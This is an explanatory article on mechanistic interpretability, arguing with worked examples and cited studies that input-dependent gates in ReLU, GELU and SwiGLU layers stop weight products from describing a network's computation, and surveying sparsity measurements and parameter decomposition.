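# Why input-dependent gating makes neural network weights hard to read

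## What does it mean to read a mechanism from weights?

A neural network computes its output from its input by arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, the weights, which are set by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks do this. Many of its methods run the network on sample inputs and look for patterns in what happens inside. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a more ambitious hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program, and so arriving at a description that holds in every context. The weights are the natural place to look for such a description, because after training they are the same for every input. A weight-only reading is a description of what a network computes, derived from its weights without running it on sampled inputs.

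### The parts of a network

The basic operation is a matrix multiplication. The input is a list of numbers, the vector x, and a weight matrix W turns it into another list. Each row of W belongs to one hidden unit (or neuron). The unit multiplies every input number by the matching weight in its row, adds up the results and adds a constant, its bias. This sum is the unit's preactivation, written z. The unit then applies a fixed function to z, and a second weight matrix carries the results onward:

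MLP(x) = W_out · act(Wx + b) + b_out

This is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and "act" is the elementwise nonlinearity, meaning that it applies to each unit's preactivation separately. The biases b and b_out need little attention, because appending a constant 1 to x turns a bias into one more column of the weight matrix (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024, *Weight-based Decomposition*).

The three relevant nonlinearities, ReLU, GELU and SiLU, each multiply the preactivation z by a gate, g(z) = act(z)/z, whose value depends on z.

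| Function | Formula | Gate g(z) | Gate at z = −2 | Gate at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 below zero, 1 above | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z), the normal distribution function | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e^(−z)) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.88 |

SiLU is also the best-known member of a family called Swish, which lends its name to SwiGLU, the layer type that Pearce and colleagues describe as prevalent in competitive open-source language models. A SwiGLU layer has three weight matrices instead of two:

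SwiGLU(x) = W_out · ( (Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx) )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each hidden unit has two preactivations, one from W and one from V, and multiplies the first by the Swish of the second. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that use a variant of SwiGLU with clamped values and an extra residual connection. For each token, a router in these models also picks four blocks of MLP weights, out of 128 in the larger model, so which weights are used also depends on the input.

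Those models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum.

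Researchers usually assume that the vectors in the stream hold features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is French", and that each feature has its own direction. The network's vector is then a sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A feature direction need not line up with any single hidden unit, and there can be more feature directions than the vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small models trained to compress 20 features into 5 numbers and then recover them. A linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. When the model had a ReLU at the output and few features were active at once in the inputs, it stored more than five features in overlapping directions. The ReLU, helped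 by a negative bias, cut off the small false signals that the overlap caused, which no linear network can do.

### Why a linear network is readable

Suppose all the nonlinearities are gone anyway. Two layers in a row then compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is a single layer with weight matrix M = W₂W₁. A hundred layers collapse in the same way. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) states the consequence: deep linear networks can represent only linear maps, however deep they are. Depth does change how such a network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derived learning curves with long plateaus followed by sudden drops in error, and the review *Neural networks* (2023) describes the process behind them, in which the network picks up the main input-output patterns of its training data one after another. But this is a matter of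 how the weights came about. To know what the finished network does, M is enough.

A matrix can still be hard to take in, and the standard tool for that is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It rewrites any matrix as a sum

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are perpendicular input directions of length one, the u's are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the singular values s are gains, none of them negative. Each term is a small rule: however much of v₁ the input contains, put s₁ times that much of u₁ into the output.

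A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show the whole procedure. Let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let W₂ have rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), with no biases. The first hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ − x₂. The product M = W₂W₁ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Scaled to length one, these two inputs are the singular directions of M, with gains 4 and 2. The network therefore multiplies what its two inputs have in common by four and the difference between them by two. Any other input is a combination of these directions. For example, (5, 1) equals 3·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1), so the output is 3·(4, 4) + 2·(2, −2) = (16, 8), the same result as multiplying (5, 1) by M directly.

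The SVD follows from M alone and covers every input; the two test inputs only made the result easy to see. The individual weights are much less informative than the product M. Doubling the first row of W₁ and halving the first column of W₂ changes four of the eight weights but leaves M unchanged.

A singular value measures how strongly the network would amplify a direction, but the size of the output also depends on how much of that direction the inputs contain. If typical inputs to the small network contain ten times as much of (1, −1) as of (1, 1), the direction with the lower gain produces five times as much output as the other. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, raises this problem for trained networks, where the largest directions in a layer's output may have little to do with the singular vectors of its weights. He also states the field's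 usually unstated assumption that people can understand linear maps of almost any size, given enough time. If they can't, he writes, mechanistic interpretability would fail even on large linear regressions.

### Three tests for a reading

These complications suggest what to ask of any method that claims to read a network from its weights.

- **Does it need sampled inputs?** A method that has to run the network on data before it can describe the network inherits the gaps in that data.
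- **Does it need an assumption about how inputs are distributed?** A calculation can avoid every sample and still take for granted that, say, preactivations follow a bell curve. Its result is then only as good as the assumption.
- **Is it shorter and clearer than the weights themselves?** The full list of weights is a perfect description of a network, and a useless one for most purposes.

The product matrix of a linear network fully passes the tests on inputs and on distribution, and it usually does well on length too. Ten linear layers of width 1,000 have ten million weights, while their product has one million. If twenty singular directions account for nearly all the gain, about 40,000 numbers describe the map closely. But dropping the remaining directions is safe only if real inputs do not concentrate on them, so this last reduction requires a little knowledge of the input distribution.

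### Attention-only transformers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to read language models this way. It studies transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. With zero layers, the model only looks up a vector for the current token (the embedding matrix W_E) and converts that vector into a score for every possible next token (the unembedding matrix W_U). The product W_U W_E is then a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, and training pushes it towards the statistics of which token follows which. In larger models, this product is one path among several, and it often stores pairs that no grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

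An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head does two separable things. It decides how much each position should draw on each earlier one, and this table of proportions is its attention pattern A. It also applies a fixed matrix, W_OV, to whatever it moves. Because the residual stream is a plain sum, the scores for the next token (the logits) of a one-layer model expand into separate paths:

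logits = W_U W_E t + Σ A·(W_U W_OV W_E) t

Here t is the sequence of tokens, the sum runs over heads, A mixes positions, and the product in brackets acts on each token separately. A second product of weights, the QK matrix, determines a score for how strongly each token attends to each other token. The attention pattern is a nonlinear function of these scores and so changes with the text. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this through a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns fixed at those values. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so we can read matrix products as we would in a linear network.

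This revealed specific behaviour. Large entries in the two tables correspond to rules of the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely". The tables also showed mistakes in the model's behaviour. A single head cannot raise "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also raising "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it stores where to look separately from what to copy. Ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model appeared to copy tokens from earlier in the text, based on the eigenvalues of their W_OV products. In a two-layer model, products of weights across layers pointed to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. When the researchers ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, the heads did what the theory predicted. The weight calculation on its own was more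 fragile. A bug in the researchers' matrix library had made the heads of the two layers look less connected than they were, and a later correction added connections to the diagram.

The framework only partly passes the test of sampled inputs. Its tables come from weights alone, but the linear map from tokens to logits requires an attention pattern, which requires a text. Each entry in that pattern also depends on more than one pair of tokens, because a head's attention always adds up to one. A token with score 0 gets all of the attention when no other token is present, but about a tenth of it when there is also a token with score 2.2. The same earlier token can therefore have ten times the effect in one sentence that it has in another, and no single table entry records this difference.

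Length is the more serious problem, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded table for a single head has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared reading it to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully known but far too large to hold in mind.

Turner and colleagues have since measured how bad this gets in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder (a wide, sparsely active layer trained on data to imitate it), then multiplied out the model's paths, which gave about 331 million weights. A weight's size was an unreliable guide to its importance. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight comes from the embedding and unembedding matrices alone, with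 no nonlinearity, so the likely cause is superposition: thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions, and some pairs end up connected by accident. The researchers then estimated each weight's effect on the model's predictions over some 537 million tokens of text. They could delete the 70 percent with the least effect and lose almost no accuracy, and ranking by effect worked far better overall than ranking by size. Shortening the description this way took a great deal of data and still left tens of millions of weights.

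MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but the 2021 framework offered little insight into them. Sharkey attributes this omission to nobody being able to linearize them. Elhage and colleagues also give this reason, naming GELU as the obstacle, and add that they had rarely found individual neurons they could interpret. In their equations for a one-layer model, the activation function is the only nonlinear step once attention patterns are held fixed. Each MLP preactivation is a linear function of the tokens, with coefficients given by a product of weight matrices, and the product W_U W_out gives the linear effect of each hidden unit on each logit. The activation function acts on each unit separately between these two steps, and because its gate depends on the input, the two products cannot be combined into one.

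## Why does an elementwise nonlinearity get in the way?

Applying ReLU, GELU or SiLU to a list of preactivations multiplies each entry by its own gate. Put the gates on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), with zeros everywhere else, and a layer with weights W₁ and W₂ becomes

f(x) = W₂ D(x) (W₁x + b₁) + b₂

This holds exactly, for every input. Multiplying out gives f(x) = M(x)x + c(x), where

M(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ and c(x) = W₂ D(x) b₁ + b₂

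M(x) is the effective linear map at x, and c(x) is its offset. The weight product W₂W₁ is the effective linear map of a network in which every gate equals 1.

### What the gates do to a matrix product

The formula is easier to picture unit by unit. Let qᵢ be the row of input weights of unit i, written as a vector, and pᵢ its column of output weights. Then

M(x) = g₁p₁q₁ᵀ + g₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

The weights alone determine each piece pᵢqᵢᵀ, so the input changes only the coefficients. With ReLU, a coefficient is 1 when its unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes an off unit as if its row of the weight matrix were zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the layer applies the same affine map (a linear map plus an offset).

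GELU and SiLU units never switch off completely, but they differ from ReLU units only in degree. Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, write the gates as sigmoid(τz), where τ sets how sharply the gate opens. SiLU has τ = 1, and ReLU is the limit as τ goes to infinity. GELU's gate is close to sigmoid(1.702z), though this approximation is about 0.01 too low at z = 2.

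SwiGLU has two preactivations per unit, w·x and v·x, so applying the formula requires choosing which one is the signal. If w·x is the signal and Swish(v·x) the gate, the effective linear map is W_out D(x) W, with the entries of Swish(Vx) on the diagonal of D(x). This gate grows without limit as v·x grows and dips to about −0.28 when v·x is near −1.3, so it is no longer a share between 0 and 1. The unit's output is (w·x)(v·x)·sigmoid(v·x), so we could equally treat v·x as the signal and (w·x)·sigmoid(v·x) as its gate. Both choices reproduce the output at the given input, but generally with different matrices. Even the effective linear map at a single input is therefore partly a matter of convention in a SwiGLU layer.

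With more layers, the gate matrices alternate with the weights:

M(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁

The gates in D₂ depend on the second layer's preactivations, which depend on the gates in D₁. Each entry of M(x) links one input number to one output number and is a sum over all paths between them through the hidden units. *GLAI* (2025) gives this expansion for ReLU networks. Each path has a fixed weight, the product of the weights along it, and contributes only when all its units are on. The path weights are readable in principle, but with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, each output has a billion of them.

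Transformers contain two other input-dependent operations, and neither is elementwise. RMS normalization divides a whole vector by its root-mean-square size, so a change in one entry rescales all the others. Softmax turns attention scores into proportions, so a change in one token's score also changes the other tokens' shares. Sabih and colleagues convert softmax through an equivalent sigmoid form, in which a token with score s gets the share sigmoid(s − t), where t is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the other tokens. The threshold t changes with the rest of the text, whereas a ReLU unit always switches at z = 0. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) expect normalization to be the easier case because it can do little complex computation. They regard MLP neurons and attention heads as the functionally rich nonlinearities.

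### Three small networks

Take one input number x and two ReLU units, with input weights 1 and −1 and no biases. If both output weights are 1, the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

Only one unit is on for positive x and only the other for negative x, so the effective linear map is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The weight product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so someone who read only the product would wrongly conclude that the network does nothing.

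Now change the second output weight to −1:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The weight product is now 2, although the network returns its input unchanged. The sign of x still determines which unit is on, but the effective linear map is 1 either way.

A decomposition by Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, explains both results. They write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The term z/2 is odd (it changes sign when z does) and |z|/2 is even (it does not). GELU also has an odd part of exactly z/2, and so does SiLU. For one hidden layer without biases it follows that

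f(x) = ½ W₂W₁x + W₂ E(W₁x)

where E is the even part of the activation function. So the weight product is not worthless here. Half of it is exactly the odd part of what the layer computes: 0 for the absolute value and 2/2 = 1 for the identity.

The weight product does not determine the even part. If we reverse the signs of both a unit's input weights and its output weights, its piece pᵢqᵢᵀ stays the same, but its even contribution changes sign. Doing this to the second unit of the identity network gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(x), which is 2x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and the weight product is still 2. In a layer with n units, up to 2ⁿ different functions can share a weight product in this way.

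The odd-part rule also fails when layers have biases or are stacked. For example, two ReLUs in a row compute ReLU(ReLU(x)) = ReLU(x), whose odd part is x/2, but halving the product once per layer would give x/4. Mijoski and Karbevski note that current models such as LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral leave out MLP biases, but the rule still fails for these models because their layers are gated. Near zero, the output of a bias-free SwiGLU layer shrinks with the square of the input's size, so there is no linear part for W_out W to describe.

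The remaining network has two inputs and one ReLU unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

The ReLU unit max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) computes the logical AND of inputs that are 0 or 1. Treating its gate as always 1 gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3, which is right for only one of the four possible inputs, x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Input | Preactivation | Gate | Output | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
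| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A better matrix would not help. To see why, compare the network's response to two input parts together with its responses to each alone. The interaction of a and b is

f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0)

For any affine map f, the quantity f(a + b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(0) is zero, because the matrix terms cancel and so do the offsets. For the AND network with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

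*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) uses a more general definition. Two inputs do not interact if the function is a sum of two functions, one ignoring the first input and the other ignoring the second. A larger set of inputs does not interact if the function is a sum of functions that each ignore at least one member of the set. If a and b change one input each and the two inputs do not interact, the four-term formula must give zero. A nonzero value therefore proves an interaction, but the inputs can interact even when the value is zero. With a = (0.5, 0) and b = (0, 0.5), the unit of the AND network is off at all four points, so the result is 0. With a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 2), it is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. So there is no single number for how strongly two inputs interact, even in a network with one unit.

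The problem is worse when larger groups of inputs interact. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. If we test any pair of these inputs while the third stays at 0, the output is always 0, so we don't detect the interaction. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why MLPs have resisted analysis, one of which is that the activation function typically introduces interactions of every order.

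Gates also break proportionality. Doubling the input to a bias-free linear network doubles the output without changing its direction. The AND network returns 1 for (1, 1) but 0 for (0.7, 0.7), even though both inputs point in the same direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, its prediction changed to cheetah. In a pure ReLU network, this can happen only if there are biases, because without them scaling an input by a positive number cannot switch any unit on or off.

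### The argument as premises

The case against reading weight products comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanism is a map from inputs to outputs.
2. That map depends on the gates.
3. The gates depend on the input.
4. So the weight product does not give the mechanism.

The argument uses "map" in two senses. In premise 1 it means the whole function f, which is the same for every input. In premise 2 it has to mean the effective linear map M(x), since only that changes with the input. The absolute value, for example, is one function with one short description, even though its slope is 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. The argument can show only that f can't be described by a single matrix (with an offset), or at least that W₂W₁ is the wrong matrix. That rules out the procedure that worked for linear networks, but not some other short description of f.

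One might also object that premise 1 is too weak a requirement for a mechanism. The identity network computes the same function as a bare wire, but it uses two units that are active on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues count as mechanisms whatever the network uses to get from its input through its hidden activations to its output, so by their definition the wire and the network differ. This makes the weight product look worse, since multiplying the matrices removes the hidden units. But it also changes what we are trying to read from the weights. The network applies the same step to every input, "compute z, then pass it on if it is positive", and the weights do specify that step.

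Premise 2 is not always true. In the identity network, the gates switch at zero but the effective linear map stays at 1. More generally, act(z) − act(−z) = z for both ReLU and GELU, so an opposed pair of units can carry any linear signal through a layer unchanged. Mijoski and Karbevski point out that d such pairs can add an arbitrary linear map on d dimensions. The conclusion still holds, because multiplying a pair's input and output weights gives twice the correct map.

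Premise 3 is open to doubt because the gates may not move much in practice. A GELU unit whose preactivation never falls below 5 has a gate within a millionth of 1, so it is effectively linear. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that most MLP computations in GPT-2 are close to linear. However, its linear substitutes are fitted to data by regression, so their matrices need not resemble W₂W₁.

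Sometimes we can tell from the weights and bias alone whether a ReLU unit can switch between on and off. After RMS normalization, an input x with d entries has length √d (ignoring any learned rescaling), so |w·x| is at most ‖w‖√d. If the bias is larger than this in magnitude, the unit is on for every input when the bias is positive and off for every input when it is negative. This test can't rule out switching in a layer without biases, because x and −x have opposite preactivations, so any unit with a nonzero preactivation is on for one of them and off for the other.

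That example also shows that the weights fully determine how the gates respond to each input, since D(x) is a function of W₁x + b₁. We lose this information only when we multiply the matrices and add up the pieces pᵢqᵢᵀ. In a linear network that sum is harmless, because the pieces always appear with the same coefficients. In a gated network, the description must list each piece separately, along with the condition that sets its coefficient. For 1,000 inputs, 4,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs, the separate matrices have eight million weights and the product has one million. We therefore have a complete account of the layer, but we lack a short one and a quick way to get answers from it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that elementwise nonlinearities obscure the relationship between weights, inputs and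 outputs, and they address this by leaving the nonlinearity out.

Some questions about a network can be answered from its weights with little computation. Tsang and colleagues multiply the absolute values of the weights from a hidden unit up to the output. With ReLU, the result is an upper limit on how strongly the output can respond to that unit, for any input. (GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so it would need a slightly larger limit.) Such limits can be loose. The same calculation, carried back to the input, gives 2 for both the absolute-value network and the identity network, although both have slopes of size 1 and they do quite different things.

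The same paper combines these limits with the size of a unit's input weights to score possible interactions, again without running the network on any input. In its tests, this method detected interactions about as well as existing methods or better. But the score leaves out the bias, which determines whether the inputs interact in the AND network. If we change the bias from −1.5 to 0, the network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ on inputs of 0 and 1, so the inputs no longer interact, but the score stays the same. The score can therefore show where an interaction might arise, but not whether one occurs on the inputs the network will receive.

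### The neuron basis

The nonlinearity also gives the reader something that a linear network cannot. Between two linear layers, one can insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse:

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

The new hidden units are arbitrary mixtures of the old ones, but the network computes the same function, so neither set is more fundamental than the other.

An activation function between the layers blocks most of these changes, because Q now has to commute with it, meaning that mixing and then activating must give the same result as activating and then mixing. A rotation by 45 degrees does not commute with ReLU. If we apply ReLU to (1, −1) and then rotate, we get (0.71, 0.71), but if we rotate first, we get (1.41, 0). Reordering the units always commutes with the activation, and with ReLU so does multiplying a unit by a positive number. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*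 (2026) restates a classical lemma that little else commutes. Conversely, the set of matrices that commute with ReLU is enough to recover the neuron axes, according to a theorem in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

The individual hidden units therefore form a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture singles out. Pearce and colleagues give this as their other reason MLPs are hard to analyse. If the meaningful features are mixtures of neurons, we would like to rewrite the layer in terms of those mixtures, but the activation function prevents this. However, a privileged basis also gives the reader a place to start. Black and colleagues describe the hypothesis behind this, that elementwise functions make networks more likely to align independent features with individual neurons.

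Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the causal part of this hypothesis on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input (here, small images) from a compressed version. Instead of applying the activation function to each neuron, Bird applied it along different directions, such as 48 directions in a layer of 24 units. After training, but not before, the internal vectors clustered around some of these directions, with no preference for the neuron axes. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks, but it doesn't show that each direction has one meaning. One neuron that Black and colleagues examined in an image classifier responded to both dog noses and metal poles. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) treats individual neurons as an artefact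 of how designers apply the function. It proposes activation functions that commute with every rotation, which would leave no neuron basis to start from.

### One unit as a rule

A single ReLU unit is easy to read from its weights, without sampling any inputs. Its input weights w and bias b set a condition, and its output weights p determine the effect. If w·x + b is positive, the unit adds (w·x + b)p to the output. The unit in the AND network implements the rule "if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, add twice the excess".

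In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the directions of each neuron's input and output weights in 12 language models. A neuron strengthens the direction it detects if its output points the same way, and removes it if its output points the opposite way. Strengthening was more common in the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tended towards removal.

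These models use SwiGLU or its GELU counterpart, so each neuron has two input directions, and the sign of its effect depends on the context. When v·x is large and positive, the neuron adds its output vector if w·x is positive and subtracts it if w·x is negative. When v·x is slightly negative, the signs reverse. With Swish, for example, if v·x = −1 and w·x = 3, the neuron subtracts about 0.8 times its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these weakly negative gates clearly matter, so we would misread those neurons if we treated Swish as a smooth ReLU. The weights determine what the neuron does in each case, but not which cases occur in real text.

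Reading rules one at a time breaks down when many units respond to the same input. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The three rules are to add x when it is above 0, to subtract twice the excess over 1, and to add back the excess over 2. Each rule is simple and correct, and their sum is a bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. At x = 10, all three units are strongly active, but their contributions of 10, −18 and 8 cancel. A sensible description of the network is that it detects values near 1, but that description fits none of the individual units. We can add up the rules by hand for three units and one input, but in a language model thousands of units take the same vector as input.

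Superposition increases the overlap because each feature feeds into many units, and any active feature can change the gates that the others pass through. Bushnaq and colleagues face this problem after splitting a small language model's weights into simpler parts. They can describe each preactivation as a sum of contributions from the parts, but every later quantity mixes many neurons, and each neuron may respond nonlinearly to all of the parts at once.

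Bushnaq and colleagues have a theoretical reason to hope that most of these possible interactions are weak. If the same layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and also does arithmetic on the months of the year, an interaction between the two would produce wrong answers, so training should weaken it. This argument applies only to parts with unrelated tasks. Parts that work on the same task, such as closing brackets, may still interact a good deal, and a part that is active on nearly every input could interact with almost every other part. The researchers think these exceptions are few enough to analyse, but say they cannot yet rule out something much more complicated.

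## How much do the gates matter in trained networks?

The gates would be a small problem in practice if most of them hardly changed between inputs. They would also be a small problem if unrelated computations rarely used the same units at the same time, because we could then read each computation by itself. There are good measurements of how often units are on, but much less evidence on how often unrelated computations share them.

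### How often units are on

The clearest figures come from models that use ReLU², the square of ReLU. Its gate is 0 when the preactivation z is negative and z when it is positive, so a unit that is off outputs exactly zero. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted these zeros as part of a method for saving memory during training. In Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters, 92.7 percent of hidden units were off on average, and the average for a single batch of text never fell below 91.8 percent. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, the share of units that were off rose quickly from about half at the start of training to 82 percent.

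If an average of 92.7 percent of units are off, the same 7.3 percent could be on for every token, so that no unit ever switches, or each unit could be on for a random 7.3 percent of tokens. In the second case, any two tokens share only about one in fourteen of their active units, and the effective linear map is almost entirely different for each token. Real models seem closer to this case. Zhu and colleagues remark that different tokens activate different units, which is why methods that skip inactive units when running a model do not carry over to training. Determining how close real models are would require the on-rate of each unit, which can't be recovered from an average over units.

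Sparsity of this kind makes a single input easier to explain, because most of the pieces pᵢqᵢᵀ have a coefficient of zero. It helps much less when someone has only the weights, because they don't know which coefficients will be zero.

Some units can be ruled out from the weights alone, without running the network. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a large fraction of the rows in an MLP's first weight matrix had less than a thousandth of the average length. These "dead neurons" barely respond to any input. The same paper found 80 percent zeros in a 1.5-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning with ReLU, though that model did not perform competitively.

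### Gated units have no exact zeros

Most current language models use SwiGLU or its GELU counterpart, whose units almost never output exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured how many small values a model can do without. They kept the largest entries of a vector, set the rest to zero, and found the highest share of zeros at which the model retained 99 percent of its accuracy. They call this share the critical sparsity. Across Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, it tended to rise with model size. It was highest for the hidden units' final outputs, and it varied considerably between tasks.

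Critical sparsity is only indirect evidence about gates, because the output of a SwiGLU unit can be small when either the signal w·x or the gate Swish(v·x) is small. When Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed entries of the gate vector alone, models tolerated this about as well as zeroing entries of the layer's input, which has not passed through any gate. (Models above roughly 30 billion parameters may tolerate zeroing the gate vector better.) So at least some of the sparsity these models tolerate is not due to closed gates.

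Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined the two factors together in Gemma 3 4B, which uses GELU in place of Swish. They plotted v·x against w·x over many tokens for one neuron in layer 22. Its output was usually near zero, with occasional large values of either sign. Most of its activations had a positive v·x, and among these, w·x was equally often positive and negative. They add that a negative v·x is uncommon in most neurons. However, we can't take this as an estimate of how often the gates are open, because their analysis concerns strong activations, and a neuron whose gate is nearly shut can hardly produce one.

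When v·x is large and positive, GELU(v·x) is close to v·x, so the neuron's output is close to (w·x)(v·x), a product of two linear functions. Doubling the input then roughly quadruples the output. Unlike a ReLU unit, which is linear while it stays on, a gated unit is still nonlinear when its gate is wide open, which is where its strongest activations occur.

These strong activations are rare but account for much of the size of the units' outputs. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) tested SwiGLU models with 9 million and 30 million parameters. The gate's preactivation v·x exceeded 0.88 in only 2.7 percent of cases in the smaller model and 5.0 percent in the larger, but those cases supplied 49 and 55 percent of the total squared size of the units' outputs. Removing this part of the gate's range from the trained models raised the validation loss by 0.40 in the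 smaller model, from 5.73, and by 0.96 in the larger, from 3.55.

Ge and colleagues also trained models with a gate that falls back towards zero for large preactivations. The final loss was within about 0.1 percent of SwiGLU's, although preactivations above 0.88 now supplied only 12 and 9 percent of the squared output. How a network uses its gates therefore depends partly on the gate function it was trained with, and similar performance doesn't imply similar use. Both models are tiny, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

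In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen strongest of the 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer. The pruned layers were poor substitutes at first, but after the researchers trained a linear correction on text, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the MLP layers. A small set of neurons seems to account for most of a layer's effect on a given token, but finding that set requires running the model on the token.

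### Splitting the weights into parts

To find out whether unrelated computations share units, we first need a way to tell the computations apart. Individual neurons don't separate them well. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the contexts in which a neuron is most active usually share a clear theme, about as clear as for a transcoder's features. But the neuron's weaker activations fall into several groups, each with its own theme.

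Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trace it through three versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from 2025, split a network's full list of parameters into several lists of the same length that add up to it. This was costly, because each part took as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from the same year, used small rank-one parts of individual matrices and tested them with random ablations (an ablation removes or weakens a part to see what changes). The third version is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a complete language model. It works as follows:

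1. **Split each matrix.** VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts u_c v_cᵀ, each of which reads one input direction v_c and writes one output direction u_c. This resembles an SVD, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. A leftover matrix makes the sum exact.
2. **Estimate which parts matter.** A second neural network, trained alongside the parts, assigns each part a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each token.
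3. **Weaken the other parts.** VPD multiplies each part by a factor between its causal importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. The leftover matrix always has importance 0.
4. **Compare the outputs.** Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates so that the model's predictions stay the same under these ablations. Further penalties favour low importance values and parts that matter on few tokens.

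The unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, which is stricter than being able to remove them all at once. In the previous section's network that detects values near 1, the contributions of the three units cancel at x = 10. Removing all three leaves the output at 0, but removing any one changes it, so if each unit is treated as a part, all three count as important. Nobody can test every combination in a real model, so VPD uses random factors together with factors chosen to do as much damage as possible.

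Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and GELU units. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available parts, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. The counts below cover the attention and MLP matrices of each layer.

| Layer | Parts in use | Important parts per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
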